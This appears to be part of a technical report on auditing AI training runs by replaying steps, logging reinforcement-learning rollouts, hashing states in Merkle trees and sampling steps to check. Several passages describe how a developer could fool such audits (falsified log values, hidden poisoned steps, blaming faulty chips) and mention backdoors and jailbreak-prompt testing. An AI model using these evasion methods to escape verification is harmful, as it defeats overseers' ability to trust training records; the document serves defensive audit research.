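| When the developer notices | What the developer does | States that replay cannot recover |
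|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Repeats step 437 correctly and continues | None |
| At step 440 | Returns to step 400 and trains again on healthy chips | None that led to the final model |
| At step 440 | Removes the faulty chip, saves the full state and continues | 437 to 439 |
| After step 500, or never | Continues | 437 to 499 |

In the last case, replay can recover 36 of the 99 states between the two checkpoints, and the other 63 are probably gone. To regenerate them, the auditor would need the exact wrong value that the chip produced, and a fingerprint or hash doesn't contain it. The stored state at step 500 includes the effects of the error, but it is still an accurate record of the model at that step. The auditor can test it and replay the steps after it.

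The longer a hardware error goes unnoticed, the less attractive it becomes to go back and repeat the steps since then. A developer who discovers the error at step 900 may decide against repeating 500 steps if the loss looks normal.

A shorter checkpoint interval means an error makes fewer states unrecoverable, because replay can restart from the next stored state. Suppose one step in 6,700 goes wrong, as in Gemini 2.5, but nobody corrects the errors. About 0.7% of all states would be unrecoverable with an interval of 100 steps, and about 7% with an interval of 1,000. This assumes that the errors are spread evenly, but a faulty chip may cause several close together. Meta already saves checkpoints more often when looking for a faulty machine, and keeping those full states would also help a later auditor.

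### What can an auditor conclude from a mismatch?

A mismatch at step 437 doesn't show that the developer did anything wrong. The original chip or the auditor's chip may have made an error. The software may contain a race condition like the one in PyTorch, or the record may be missing a setting. The developer may also have trained on an undeclared batch or edited the weights.

The auditor can narrow down the cause of a mismatch by repeating the step on several healthy machines. If the repeats differ, something is wrong with the replay. If they match each other but not the recorded hash, the cause probably lies in the original run or its record. The auditor can then replay from step 500. If those steps match, the code and settings are probably right in general, and something specific happened between steps 437 and 500.

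It also matters which machine the hash came from. In data-parallel training, many machines may hold copies of the same weights. Elsen and colleagues explain that if one machine's gradient contains an error before the machines add their gradients together, every copy gets the same wrong weights, so comparing the copies won't reveal the error. An error in one machine's weight update, however, makes its copy differ from the rest. They once found that a third of their machines had one checksum and the rest had another, because an error had occurred while the machines were passing along the summed gradients. No single hash describes the whole run in such a case, so the developer should record one for each copy.

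A developer who blames a faulty chip may be able to provide it for testing. In Lei and colleagues' study, every faulty GPU eventually made errors again, after anything from seconds to days. But a faulty chip can pass for a while. One GPU passed every test after a reboot and failed again a month later. A failed test doesn't prove the developer's explanation either, since a dishonest developer could edit the weights at step 437 and blame a chip already known to be bad. An alert recorded during the run, identifying the step and the chip, is better evidence, provided the developer can't have written it afterwards.

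## Can reinforcement learning be replayed?

In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data during the run, whereas pre-training batches exist before the run starts. The model attempts a task, and the text or series of actions it produces in one attempt is called a rollout. A grader scores the rollout, and the update makes high-scoring rollouts more likely.

In reinforcement learning, the batch x(t) in the equation S(t) = F(S(t−1), x(t)) depends on the weights from earlier steps. An auditor with S(400), the seeds and the list of tasks doesn't have x(401), and must either read it from a log or regenerate it with the model. Regeneration must reproduce every token exactly, because one different token changes the rest of the rollout, and probably its score and the weight update too.

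### Why the batches are hard to recreate

Large systems often generate rollouts and update the weights at the same time. LMSYS's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion weights, on coding tasks. Thirty-two GPUs generated rollouts while another 32 updated the weights. Neither group waited for the other, so the weights used to generate rollouts were on average 1.7 steps out of date. In such a run, the batch for step 437 might contain rollouts from the weights of steps 434, 435 and 436. The weights can also change in the middle of a long rollout, in which case the auditor needs to know the token at which each new version took over.

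An auditor needs more than a stored checkpoint to restart this process. The batch for step 401 may contain rollouts that began with the weights of step 398, so the auditor also needs those weights, or a copy of every rollout that was finished or in progress at step 400.

Timing also affects which rollouts go into each batch. Miles puts finished rollouts into a buffer, and the trainer takes them from it. A rollout that finishes a second later in the replay may go into the next batch. The developer can also set rules for discarding rollouts or rejecting old ones.

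Some causes of variation lie outside the training system. The grader may be another model, and an agent may use websites or services whose replies change. *TRACER* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to manage what an agent keeps in its context. It sets seeds for every random choice in its own program, but notes that these seeds can't control the replies of remote models or live services.

### Storing the rollouts or generating them again

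If the developer stores the rollouts, the auditor can feed them to the trainer in their original order and repeat only the weight updates. This is close to replaying pre-training, and it needs the same deterministic training kernels. Regenerating the rollouts also requires deterministic text generation, a repeatable grader and an environment that gives the same replies. The two methods answer different questions:

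| Audit question | With stored rollouts | With regenerated rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| What were the weights at step 437? | Yes | Yes |
| Which rollouts did the model train on just before that? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the grader really give these scores? | Yes, if the grader still runs and is repeatable | Yes, on the same condition |
| Did the model really write these rollouts? | Only a rough check | Yes |
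| What would have happened under a different scoring rule? | Only for the first few updates | Yes, if the environment can respond to new actions |

The last question is difficult to answer from stored rollouts because a new scoring rule changes the weights. The changed model would have generated different rollouts, which are not in the log.

For the rough check, the auditor replays the updates and uses the resulting weights to compute how likely each recorded token was. If the log gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the auditor gets 0.599, rounding may explain the difference. If the auditor gets 0.001 for many tokens, someone may have inserted text that the model didn't write. This check can't detect selective use of genuine rollouts. A developer could generate 1,000 rollouts and train only on the 64 that show a certain behaviour, and every token would look plausible. The log therefore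 needs to include the discarded rollouts.

The auditor can also combine the methods by recovering the weights from stored rollouts, then regenerating a random sample of those rollouts to confirm that the model produced them.

### What goes into the rollout log

Saving the text is not enough, because the same text can correspond to different tokens. A model may write "unhappy" as two tokens, "un" and "happy", while a program that converts the text back into tokens produces only one. Miles therefore saves the exact token IDs and marks which tokens came from the model and which from a tool.

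The log also needs the probability the model gave each token when generating it. Many update rules divide the token's current probability by this original one. If the original was 0.20 and the current one is 0.25, the ratio is 1.25. A replay that recomputed the original as 0.21 would get a ratio of 1.19 and make a different update.

For mixture-of-experts models, Miles records which experts handled each token during generation and makes the trainer use the same ones. An exact replay needs these choices because they are part of the trainer's input. The log must also record how the trainer grouped the rollouts. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a system that adjusts the number of small batches on each device to the workload, which can change the order in which gradients are added.

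The GLM-5.2 run gives an idea of the size. It lasted 100 steps, with a batch size of 64 and at most about 65,000 tokens per rollout. If each batch contained 64 rollouts of the maximum length, the run used 416 million tokens. The estimate below assumes that 75 layers each choose 8 of 256 experts for every token:

| Data | Bytes per token | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | 4 | 1.7 GB |
| Original probabilities | 4 | 1.7 GB |
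| Choice of experts | 600 | 250 GB |

The log for the whole run totals about 253 GB, nearly all of it for the experts. One full-state checkpoint of this model takes 10.4 TB at 14 bytes per weight, so the log is about 2.4% of that size. If the 64 refers to tasks, with eight attempts at each, the log would be about 2 TB. Discarded rollouts would add to this.

Some training methods need far more data per token. DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teacher models, which rated the rollouts it generated. For each token in a rollout, a teacher gives a probability for every entry in a vocabulary of more than 100,000. At two bytes per probability, one teacher's output for 416 million tokens would take 83 TB. DeepSeek considered storing all the teachers' outputs impractical, even on disk. Its system instead keeps each teacher's last internal state for each token and recomputes the probabilities from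 it. An auditor could do the same with the final part of each teacher model, or rerun the teachers in full.

Developers may already save part of the log for other reasons. DeepSeek's system saves each token as soon as the model generates it, so that an interrupted rollout can continue. Restarting interrupted rollouts from scratch would bias training towards short answers. For example, if half of all answers take one minute and half take ten, an interruption after five minutes destroys the long ones. If the system draws new answers to replace them, half of those will be short, and the share of short answers rises from 50% to 75%. Repeating the same random choices with deterministic generation would avoid the bias, but the model would have to regenerate the lost text. A developer who keeps these token records after the run has much of what an auditor needs.

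### Why other people's requests can change a rollout

An inference engine, the program that runs a model to generate text, processes requests in batches. DeepSeek wrote its kernels to be batch-invariant, so that a token's computed probabilities don't depend on which other requests share its batch. Ordinary engines lack this property because the order in which they add numbers can change with the number of requests.

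A rounding difference can change the generated text even with a fixed seed. For example, if the program draws the random number 0.5 and writes "yes" only when that word's probability is higher, it writes "yes" at a probability of 0.5001 but something else at 0.4999.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, drew attention to this problem in September 2025. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), it argues that output varies mainly because the load on the server changes, not because of a race between processors. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by running Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load with random sampling switched off. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33.

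An auditor can't rely on processing one request at a time to reproduce the original rollouts. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model with a fixed seed produces the same output every time under those conditions, but that output may not match a rollout that the original run generated on a busy server.

The number of GPUs that share a model can also affect the replay. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes kernels that add numbers in the same tree-shaped order however many GPUs divide the work. Without such kernels, the auditor has to split the model as the original run did.

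### What batch invariance costs

The published figures vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

| System | Compared with ordinary generation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' kernels, 2025 | 61.5% more time | LMSYS |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2025 | 24% to 55% more time | LMSYS |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2026 | 1.59 to 6.34 times the delay per token | Xin and colleagues |
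| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, 2026 | 2.83 to 10.3 times the delay per token | Xin and colleagues |
| Detent, 2026 | 1.01 to 1.22 times the delay per token | Xin and colleagues |

SGLang and vLLM are widely used open-source engines. The 2025 figures come from LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which reports an average slowdown of 34% for two of the three attention kernels it tested. In one test, 50 trials of the same prompt produced 18 different outputs without the deterministic mode and only one with it. vLLM's current documentation, *Batch Invariance*, describes the feature as in beta and warns that it may reduce performance, but gives no figure.

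The largest delays in the table overstate the slowdown for reinforcement learning. They come from tests where requests arrived faster than the slower engines could handle them, so a queue built up. Total output matters more for a training run. Xin and colleagues measured this for rollouts of three models, and their figures imply that SGLang's deterministic mode took 25% to 55% longer than ordinary generation, much as LMSYS found. Detent took 9% to 19% longer.

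Detent is faster because it keeps most of the engine's fast kernels. Many of them are batch-invariant on their own, but the engine chooses among them according to the batch, and two kernels can round the same sum differently. Detent analyses the code that makes this choice and finds the smallest set of values to hold constant so that the batch no longer affects the choice. For Llama-3.1-70B, six values were enough. A tuning program then picks the fastest constants for the expected workload, a step that took 10 to 19 minutes.

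With fixed seeds, all 512 test rollouts from each of three models, the largest with 70 billion weights, repeated bit for bit in different batches. SGLang's deterministic mode failed a related test because its seeded rollouts changed whenever another request in the batch used a different sampling method, but not when all requests used the same one.

Detent's results match only if the auditor uses the same model, engine, hardware setup and constants, so the constants belong in the training record. Constants tuned for the wrong workload can also slow generation, which took 4.17 times as long in the worst case.

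Developers have their own reasons to want the trainer and the inference engine to match exactly. The trainer recomputes the probabilities of each rollout, and with ordinary kernels its results differ slightly from the engine's. In Xin and colleagues' tests with an 8-billion-weight model, the probabilities matched exactly for at most 48% of tokens. Such mismatches can make training unstable. In a test on a smaller model with the ordinary engine, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 between steps 299 and 500. With Detent, the trainer and engine matched exactly and the reward rose to 0.843, though the run took 18% more time per token.

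### What training frameworks support

LMSYS and the developers of slime, a reinforcement-learning framework, ran the same training twice on Qwen3-8B and got identical curves. This required SGLang's deterministic mode and deterministic training settings, including an older version of FlashAttention. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a run in which the trainer and the inference engine matched bit for bit. The run used a model with 1.7 billion weights, took 2.4 times as long as usual, and alternated between generation and training on one machine, which is uncommon in large runs.

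Miles can also make its trainer and engine agree exactly, but only for the Qwen 3 family. For DeepSeek-V4 Flash on AMD chips, LMSYS's *Bringing DeepSeek-V4 Flash RL Training to AMD Instinct MI355X GPUs with Miles* (2026) reports a bounded but nonzero difference between the two.

The framework verl has a setting for full determinism. Hu, Huang and colleagues report in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, documentation updated in June 2026, that the setting typically reduces throughput by 10% to 30%. The loss can be much greater if another model scores the rollouts, because verl then has to score them one at a time. Hu and colleagues recommend the setting for debugging, testing and research, but advise against using it in production. It works only with the vLLM engine, and if an operation has no deterministic version, the program prints a warning and continues.

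The setting also excludes agents that take several turns. Hu and colleagues explain that tool calls take a different amount of time in each run, so requests reach the engine in a different order, which they call inherent to such tasks. But part of the problem may be avoidable. In verl, a rollout's seed depends on which copy of the engine handles it. If each rollout kept the same seed whichever copy handled it, and the engine were fully batch-invariant, the order of arrival shouldn't change the text. Detent's results suggest this, but Xin and colleagues have yet to apply Detent to agent training.

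verl includes a tool that saves rollouts and feeds them back in place of new ones. Its documentation, *SkipManager*, updated in November 2026, describes the tool as an aid to debugging and profiling. An audit would need stricter rules. The tool checks that the saved files exist but not that their contents are intact. If there are too few rollouts, it reuses some of them, and one setting substitutes rollouts from a different step. Some requests can bypass the tool and generate new text. An audit version should stop with an error in all these cases.

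### Replaying long agent tasks

Suppose a model learns to break into computer systems during thousands of long tasks in which it runs commands and reads the results. If the developer kept the rollouts, an auditor can recover the weights without rerunning the commands, because the rollouts already include the results. The auditor can then find the step at which the capability appeared and read what the model was doing just before.

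Regenerating the same rollouts is much harder, because the environment has to respond the same way each time. DeepSeek's system keeps an ordered log of every command and its result in each sandbox, the isolated computer where an agent works, so engineers can reproduce a past session. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) goes further for programming tasks by freezing the software packages that an agent can install and recording replies from the web. It also ran each task's tests three times and discarded tasks whose results varied, which made up 6.8% of one collection. Some unreliable tasks probably remain, since a test that fails at random once in 20 runs has an 86% chance of giving the same result three times.

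Recorded replies are enough only if the model takes exactly the same actions. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed list of replies fails once an agent asks a different question. Exact generation avoids this problem because the agent repeats its original questions, but if generation is only approximate, a single changed token can lead to a command that has no recorded reply.

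An auditor can still test parts of the process separately. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that takes some parts of an agent's run from a recording and executes the others live. An auditor could use this approach to run the grader on recorded actions and check the scores. The paper's tests covered only six recorded failures with simulated models, which is far less than a training run.

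Stored rollouts can't show whether the model would have learned to break into systems if the grader had penalised doing so. To find out, the developer would have to retrain the model from an earlier checkpoint, in an environment that can respond to actions the original model never took.

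## How can an auditor confirm that regenerated weights are the original ones?

Suppose an auditor of the toy run regenerates the weights at step 437 by replaying steps 401 to 437. Nobody stored the original weights from that step, so the auditor needs something else from the original run to compare against, and a hash is enough. If the developer hashed the training state after step 437 during the original run, the auditor can hash the regenerated state and check whether the two hashes match.

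A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256 or BLAKE3, turns data of any length into a short string, usually 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash, so in practice a match means that the regenerated weights are bitwise identical to the originals. If the hashes differ, an auditor can't tell how far apart the weights are, because one wrong bit in one weight changes the hash as thoroughly as a different model would. Checks that tolerate small differences, such as Proof-of-Learning, therefore have to compare the weights themselves.

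If the developer kept no hash for step 437, the auditor can replay another 63 steps, to step 500, and compare the result with the stored checkpoint. Two runs that have diverged almost never become identical again, so a match at step 500 is good evidence for all 99 states between that checkpoint and the previous one.

Hashes should cover more than the weights. For each training step, Xia and colleagues' ReplayAudit system records the step number, a link to the previous record, and hashes of the state before the step, the state after it, the batch and the agreed settings. In tests, a provider could swap the base model unnoticed if the settings hash was left out, and could train on undeclared data if the batch hash was left out.

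### Storing a hash is cheap, but computing it may not be

A 32-byte hash for each of Open-1B's 80,957 steps takes up 2.6 MB in total, whereas storing the full state after every step would take about 1.3 million GB.

Computing a hash is slower because the program has to read the entire state. Hashing took 6 seconds per step for Open-1B, or 5.6 days over the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues found that adding machines doesn't speed up hashing, because each machine holds a complete copy of the state and divides the hashing among its own eight GPUs. Training does get faster with more machines, so hashing's share of the time rose from 4.9% on one machine to 21.4% on six.

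Hashing takes much less time when training changes only a few weights. In ReplayAudit's tests, which fine-tuned a small set of added weights, hashing the state made each step at most 0.74% longer. The deterministic kernels that made replay possible added far more time, between 13% and 77%.

A GPU can hash quickly if the program cuts the data into chunks, hashes them all at once and then hashes the list of results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that uses this method to audit fine-tuning and text generation in the cloud. Hashing still accounted for most of the time AFTUNE added to training. An auditor has to use the same chunk size and order as the original hash, or identical weights will give a different result.

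The developer can also hash less often. Hashing every tenth step would have cut the time Open-1B spent on hashing to an average of 0.6 seconds per step, and an auditor could still trace an error to within ten steps.

### Joining the hashes in a Merkle tree

A developer who hands over 1,000 hashes could later try to replace one of them. A Merkle tree, or hash tree, combines all the hashes into a single hash called the root. For four training steps, the program hashes the first two steps' hashes together, does the same with the last two, and then hashes the two results to get the root. Changing anything in any step changes the root.

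The tree also lets the developer prove what the record contains for one step without revealing the others. To show that the hash for step 3 belongs to the tree, the developer supplies it with the hash for step 4 and the combined hash for steps 1 and 2. The auditor recomputes the root from these three hashes and checks that it matches the expected root. The number of extra hashes grows slowly with the length of the run, from 10 for 1,000 steps to 17 (544 bytes) for Open-1B.

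*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) proposed putting checkpoints, settings and the order of the data into a hash tree, so that a developer with confidential training data would have to disclose only the data for the steps an auditor checks. Xia and colleagues' design adds a secret random number to each record before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could guess what a record contains, hash the guess and see whether the hashes match.

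### Why the root has to leave the developer's hands early

In Berghoff's scheme, the developer signs the root of the hash tree, which identifies who made the root but doesn't prove when. If the developer edits the weights at step 437 and rehashes every later state, the new tree is as consistent as the old one. A root that first appears when the auditor asks for it therefore proves little. The developer should deposit the root with a third party before anyone knows which steps the auditor will check.

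A developer who submits only a single root hash at the end of a run can rewrite the record until then. Submitting hashes throughout the run, as AFTUNE does, is safer. The auditor should still wait until training has finished to run the checks. Jin and colleagues warn that a provider who can watch an audit in progress may learn which parts the auditor tends to check, and cheat elsewhere.

The choice of steps must also be unpredictable. Xia and colleagues' design selects the steps by combining the root with a random number that a public service publishes after the developer has submitted the root. The developer must submit only one root, because with several it could wait for the random number and then present whichever record passes.

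The developer computes the hashes, so even a root submitted on time may belong to an invented record, and only replay can test whether it does. A replay from step 400 to step 500 confirms that one recorded state leads to the next, and replaying all ten intervals would connect the final weights to the initial ones. Jin and colleagues rely on a similar chain, which starts from a published hash of the base model and from data the client supplied.

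### How many steps does the auditor have to check?

An auditor who only wants the weights at step 437 can replay the stretch of training that leads to that step and compare hashes. Checking that the developer computed the whole run as declared takes much more computation, so auditors usually propose checking a random sample.

Suppose k of a run's N steps are wrong and the auditor checks s steps at random. The chance of picking at least one wrong step is

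1 − C(N−k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that miss every wrong step. With four steps, one of them wrong, there are six ways to choose two steps and three of them miss the wrong one, so the chance of detection is 50%.

For a run of 200 steps, the formula gives:

| Wrong steps | Chance of detection with 10 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
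|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 180 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 74 |
| 10 | 40.9% | 41 |

Sampling works well against a provider that skips a large part of the training to save money, but badly when a few altered steps are enough to do harm. The chance of catching a single wrong step equals the share of steps checked, so a 90% chance requires checking 90% of the steps. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Most of Open-1B's steps processed 1,152 sequences, so one step could easily include a few poisoned ones.

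Berghoff describes how a developer could hide more. The record could show 100 training steps between two checkpoints when the developer actually ran thousands, many of them on poisoned data. Only that interval is wrong, and an auditor who doesn't replay it can't tell how many steps it really contained. Berghoff considers checking the intervals in which the weights changed most, but the developer could falsify the neighbouring checkpoints to spread the change out.

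Replaying from a checkpoint also covers the steps between it and the chosen step, which raises the chance of detection. Xia and colleagues calculate that, with a checkpoint every five steps, ten checks would have a 55% probability of covering at least one of five skipped updates, compared with 22.8% if each check covered only the chosen step. But those ten checks involve replaying about 30 steps, and checking 30 separate steps would give almost the same probability.

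Jin and colleagues argue that even a modest chance of detection is a strong deterrent, because being caught once would destroy a provider's reputation. This is plausible for a company selling fine-tuning to many clients, but less convincing for a developer who expects to gain a great deal from one hidden change. Xia and colleagues also note that financial deterrence requires enforceable penalties.

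### Sealing, challenge and replay in ReplayAudit

ReplayAudit puts these pieces together for a client who pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model:

1. Before training, the client and the provider fix the base model, data and settings, and publish hashes of them.
2. The provider trains the model, records every step and saves the full state at regular intervals.
3. The provider seals the record by sending the auditor the root and a hash of the final weights.
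4. A random draw then selects the steps to check.
5. The provider hands over the necessary checkpoints and batches. The auditor replays up to each selected step and compares the states, the loss and the size of the weight update with the record.

Xia and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-weight model that they fine-tuned for 100 steps, saving a checkpoint every five. They planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The audit picked ten steps at random. Seven passed, and then step 35 failed because the record gave an update size of zero while the replay gave 0.085. The audit stopped after 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. The random draw had missed step 19, and the audit ended before it reached step 51. Separate checks of those two steps found both faults.

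An audit like this is fair only if honest training always passes. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps exactly: 900 from a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, 900 from a Llama model with 8 billion and 300 from a Qwen model with 14 billion. Every replay used the same type of GPU and the same software as the original.

They also tested whether the training log could guide the sample. Their method ranks the steps by how unusual the change in loss and the size of the update are, and spends about 80% of the checks on the top 15%, or fewer once it has checked all the steps in that group. The remaining checks are random. They calculated how many checks would give a 90% chance of picking an altered step in a 100-step run of a 1.5-billion-weight model, then timed complete audits of that size:

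| Alteration | Checks, purely random | Checks, guided | Audit time with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| Learning rate four times too high at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

Guiding the checks helped when the altered steps stood out. But none of the five skipped updates ranked in the top 15%, so the 15 checks made there missed all of them.

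A real auditor could not count on these savings. Xia and colleagues calculated how many checks were needed using their knowledge of the altered steps, which an auditor wouldn't have. The provider also writes the log, so it could falsify entries. When the researchers replaced the values at the altered steps of a 200-step run with ordinary-looking ones, guided sampling needed 92 checks and random sampling 74. The false values would fail a check, but they make the auditor less likely to check those steps.

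### When the auditor may not see the weights

ReplayAudit requires the provider to hand over its checkpoints, which a company with a secret model will refuse to do. AFTUNE instead runs the check on the provider's premises, inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that lets outsiders verify which program it is running. In Jin and colleagues' tests, this environment had only 16 GB of memory, too little for a large model and its optimizer state.

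AFTUNE therefore divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps. The provider stores the data that passes between neighbouring groups of layers at every step, so that an auditor can check a block on its own, but saves the weights and optimizer state less often. If the auditor picks a block with no saved state, the provider replays training from the last checkpoint before it, and the result must match the recorded hash bit for bit.

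Some layers have no deterministic kernels, so replay can't recover their state. AFTUNE puts these layers in their own blocks and saves them at the start of every group of steps, or at every step if each group contains only one. The rest of the model can keep its sparse checkpoints, because the provider has stored the inputs and outputs of the nondeterministic layers and doesn't have to rerun them to replay the others. One of the four models tested, the image model DINOv2-Giant, needed this treatment.

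The stored data takes up a lot of space. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, a typical setup used 146 GB for 128 steps and made training take 21% longer. With the AdamW optimizer, these figures rose to 207 GB and 33%. AFTUNE's final check also accepts small numerical differences, because the protected processor rounds differently from the GPUs that did the training.

### Finding the first disputed step

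If two parties each run all 1,000 steps of the toy run from the same starting state and get different final weights, they can use binary search to find the step where their runs diverged. They first compare their hashes for step 500. If the hashes match, the runs diverged later, so they compare step 750 next. If not, they compare step 250. After about ten comparisons, they find a step where they agree on the state before it but not on the state after it. A referee then has to re-run only that step.

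In Verde, Arun and colleagues adapt this idea from earlier work on ordinary computer programs. Hashing a large model after every step is slow, so each party first hashes only a few states, perhaps every hundredth step in the toy run. If the hashes match at step 400 but differ at step 500, both parties re-run that stretch and hash every tenth step. They then re-run the ten disputed steps and hash each one, for a total of 110 re-run steps each. Because hashes are small, Verde sends a batch of them in each round, whereas a binary search would send one. With 20 hashes per round, each party re-runs less than 6% of the training.

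Even one step may be too much work for the referee to rerun, so Verde then narrows the dispute to a single operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication. Each party lists the hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in the step, and the referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ. If the parties disagree about an input, the referee can settle the dispute from the hashes alone. If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee recomputes that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The hash of each state is the root of a Merkle tree over these operations, so neither party can change its account partway through the dispute.

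Unlike sampling, this method catches even a single altered step, because the other party has run the whole computation. But it at least doubles the compute needed for training, and it only works if one of the parties is honest. If both cheated, the referee would expose one and accept the other's wrong result. Honest parties must also get identical bits on different hardware, which is why Arun and colleagues built RepOps. An honest party may still lose a dispute because of a faulty chip.

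For a large run, binary search is more useful within a single interval between checkpoints. If an auditor's replay from step 400 doesn't match the checkpoint at step 500, the auditor and the developer can find the disputed step in seven comparisons.

### Checking during training

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that leaves the auditor much less to re-run. A separate program runs alongside the training and replays about 1% of the steps. It produces a signed certificate that an outsider can check on an ordinary processor without training anything.

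The program also has to make sure that nobody swaps the weights between the steps it replays. Hashing all the weights every time would be slow, so it hashes a much smaller sketch, made by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed matrix. For example, a simple sketch of three weights a, b and c might be the single number a + 2b + 3c. Changing one weight changes the sketch, so a cheater would have to change at least one other weight to compensate. A real sketch contains many such sums, so a hidden change would have to affect many weights. When Liu and Sharma tried to change a model's behaviour while keeping its sketch the same, they could detect every attempt from the sketch.

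The program first records a step's result, then uses a random number that depends on the record to decide whether to replay the step. The developer therefore can't cheat only on steps that won't be replayed. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest on two GPUs took up to 1.19 times as long as usual and used up to 1.11 times as much memory.

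Replaying 1% of the steps can miss a small number of wrong ones, as any sample can. The chance of catching at least one wrong step is 95% if there are 300 of them, 63% if there are 100, and only 1% if there is just one. The auditor must also trust a program that runs on the developer's computer. Liu and Sharma protect the program by scrambling its code and assume that the developer can't forge its output. This is a strong assumption, because the developer controls the machine. Cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly would be safer but slower.

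The certificate contains only a few sampled weights, so an auditor who wants to test the model at step 437 still has to regenerate the full set. The auditor can then use the sketches to help confirm the result, by multiplying the regenerated weights by the same matrices and looking for the resulting hash in the certificate.

### A match does not make the data safe

If the declared training data includes documents that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, a replay will still reproduce the weights exactly and every hash will match, because the developer trained the model as recorded. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from what ReplayAudit can detect. Berghoff also says that someone still has to search the data for poisoned examples, and in 2020 judged the available methods unreliable against sophisticated attacks.

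Exact replay does make that search worthwhile, because the auditor knows that the data being examined produced the weights in the steps that matched. Liu and Sharma's certificate also includes fingerprints of short passages, which let an outsider check whether a particular text was in the training data. But to find the insecure-code documents this way, the outsider would already need to know some of their text.

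## Are approximately reproduced weights good enough as evidence?

Suppose an auditor replays steps 401 to 500 of the toy run on newer chips and gets weights that are close to the stored checkpoint at step 500 but don't match its hash. The weights regenerated for step 437 are probably not exact either. They may still be useful, depending on how far they could have drifted in 37 steps and what the auditor wants to claim about them.

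### How a small difference grows during training

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how much a tiny change to the weights during training affects the finished network. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, up to a chosen step and made two copies. They slightly changed the weights of one copy, then trained both to the end on the same batches with deterministic arithmetic, so any difference between the finished networks came from that change. The changes ranged from adjusting a single weight to adding noise about a tenth as large as the network's random starting weights.

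They compared the finished networks in three main ways:

- **Distance between the weights.** This shows how far apart the two sets of weights ended up.
- **Loss barrier.** The researchers mixed the two networks' weights in different proportions and measured the loss of each mixture. If a weight is 1 in one network and 3 in the other, an equal mixture has 2. When the mixtures work about as well as the two networks, the barrier is near zero and both have reached the same region of good solutions. A sharp rise in the loss means that they have reached different regions.
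- **Internal representations.** This measures how similarly the last layers of the two networks respond to the same images.

Changes made earlier in training had larger effects. At the very start, changing a single weight was enough to produce a large barrier. Only 0.5% of the way through training, the same small changes had much less effect. Halfway through, only changes of about a tenth of the starting scale produced any barrier. Internal representations also differed more after earlier and larger changes. In these image networks, a greater distance between the weights went with a higher barrier.

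Two networks can have different weights but do the same thing if they differ only in the order of their neurons. Kwok and colleagues reordered the neurons to match the networks as well as possible, but this didn't lower the barriers. They conclude that the networks had probably learned different functions.

*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a turning point in similar experiments with a change of only 0.0000001. It came at about step 2,500 for VGG-16, another image classifier, and between steps 100 and 500 for ResNet-20. Changes made before the turning point led to networks that often classified test images differently, while later changes had far less effect. With VGG-16, a large barrier appeared only after training passed step 2,500, even if the change was made much earlier. An early replay can therefore look accurate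 by this measure and still lead to a different solution.

It is hard to say when a large language model's training would become stable in this way, because it commonly combines four techniques that have opposing effects on stability. Kwok and colleagues found that larger batches and a longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually, made training more stable. Adam and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, made it less stable.

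Language models also behaved differently in fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, from checkpoints at different stages of its pre-training. On two of the five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pre-training gave the largest barriers. Longer pre-training could also make OLMo, a model with about a billion weights, less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. In the fine-tuned language models, the distance between two models' weights had little or no relation to the barrier between them, so close weights are not a reliable sign that two such models have found the same solution.

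An approximate replay is also less controlled than these experiments. Kwok and colleagues made one change and kept everything else identical, whereas a replay on different chips adds new rounding differences at every step.

### What happens when a language model trains again from the same seed

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* provides a direct measurement. The researchers repeated the pre-training of a language model with a billion weights twice, using the original seed, data order and starting weights. They gave the original and both re-runs the same safety training, then tested them on 3,212 prompts designed to get around it. For each pair of models, they calculated how closely the two agreed on which prompts worked, where 1 means perfect agreement:

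| Models compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two copies of one pre-trained model, with safety training in a different order | 0.985 |
| Models from different pre-training runs with the same seed | 0.844 |
| Models from pre-training runs with different seeds | 0.814 |

Reusing the seed therefore recovered very little of what was particular to the original model. The change of hardware doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the two re-runs used the same type of GPU and were still only slightly more correlated with each other (0.851) than with the original (0.839 and 0.842).

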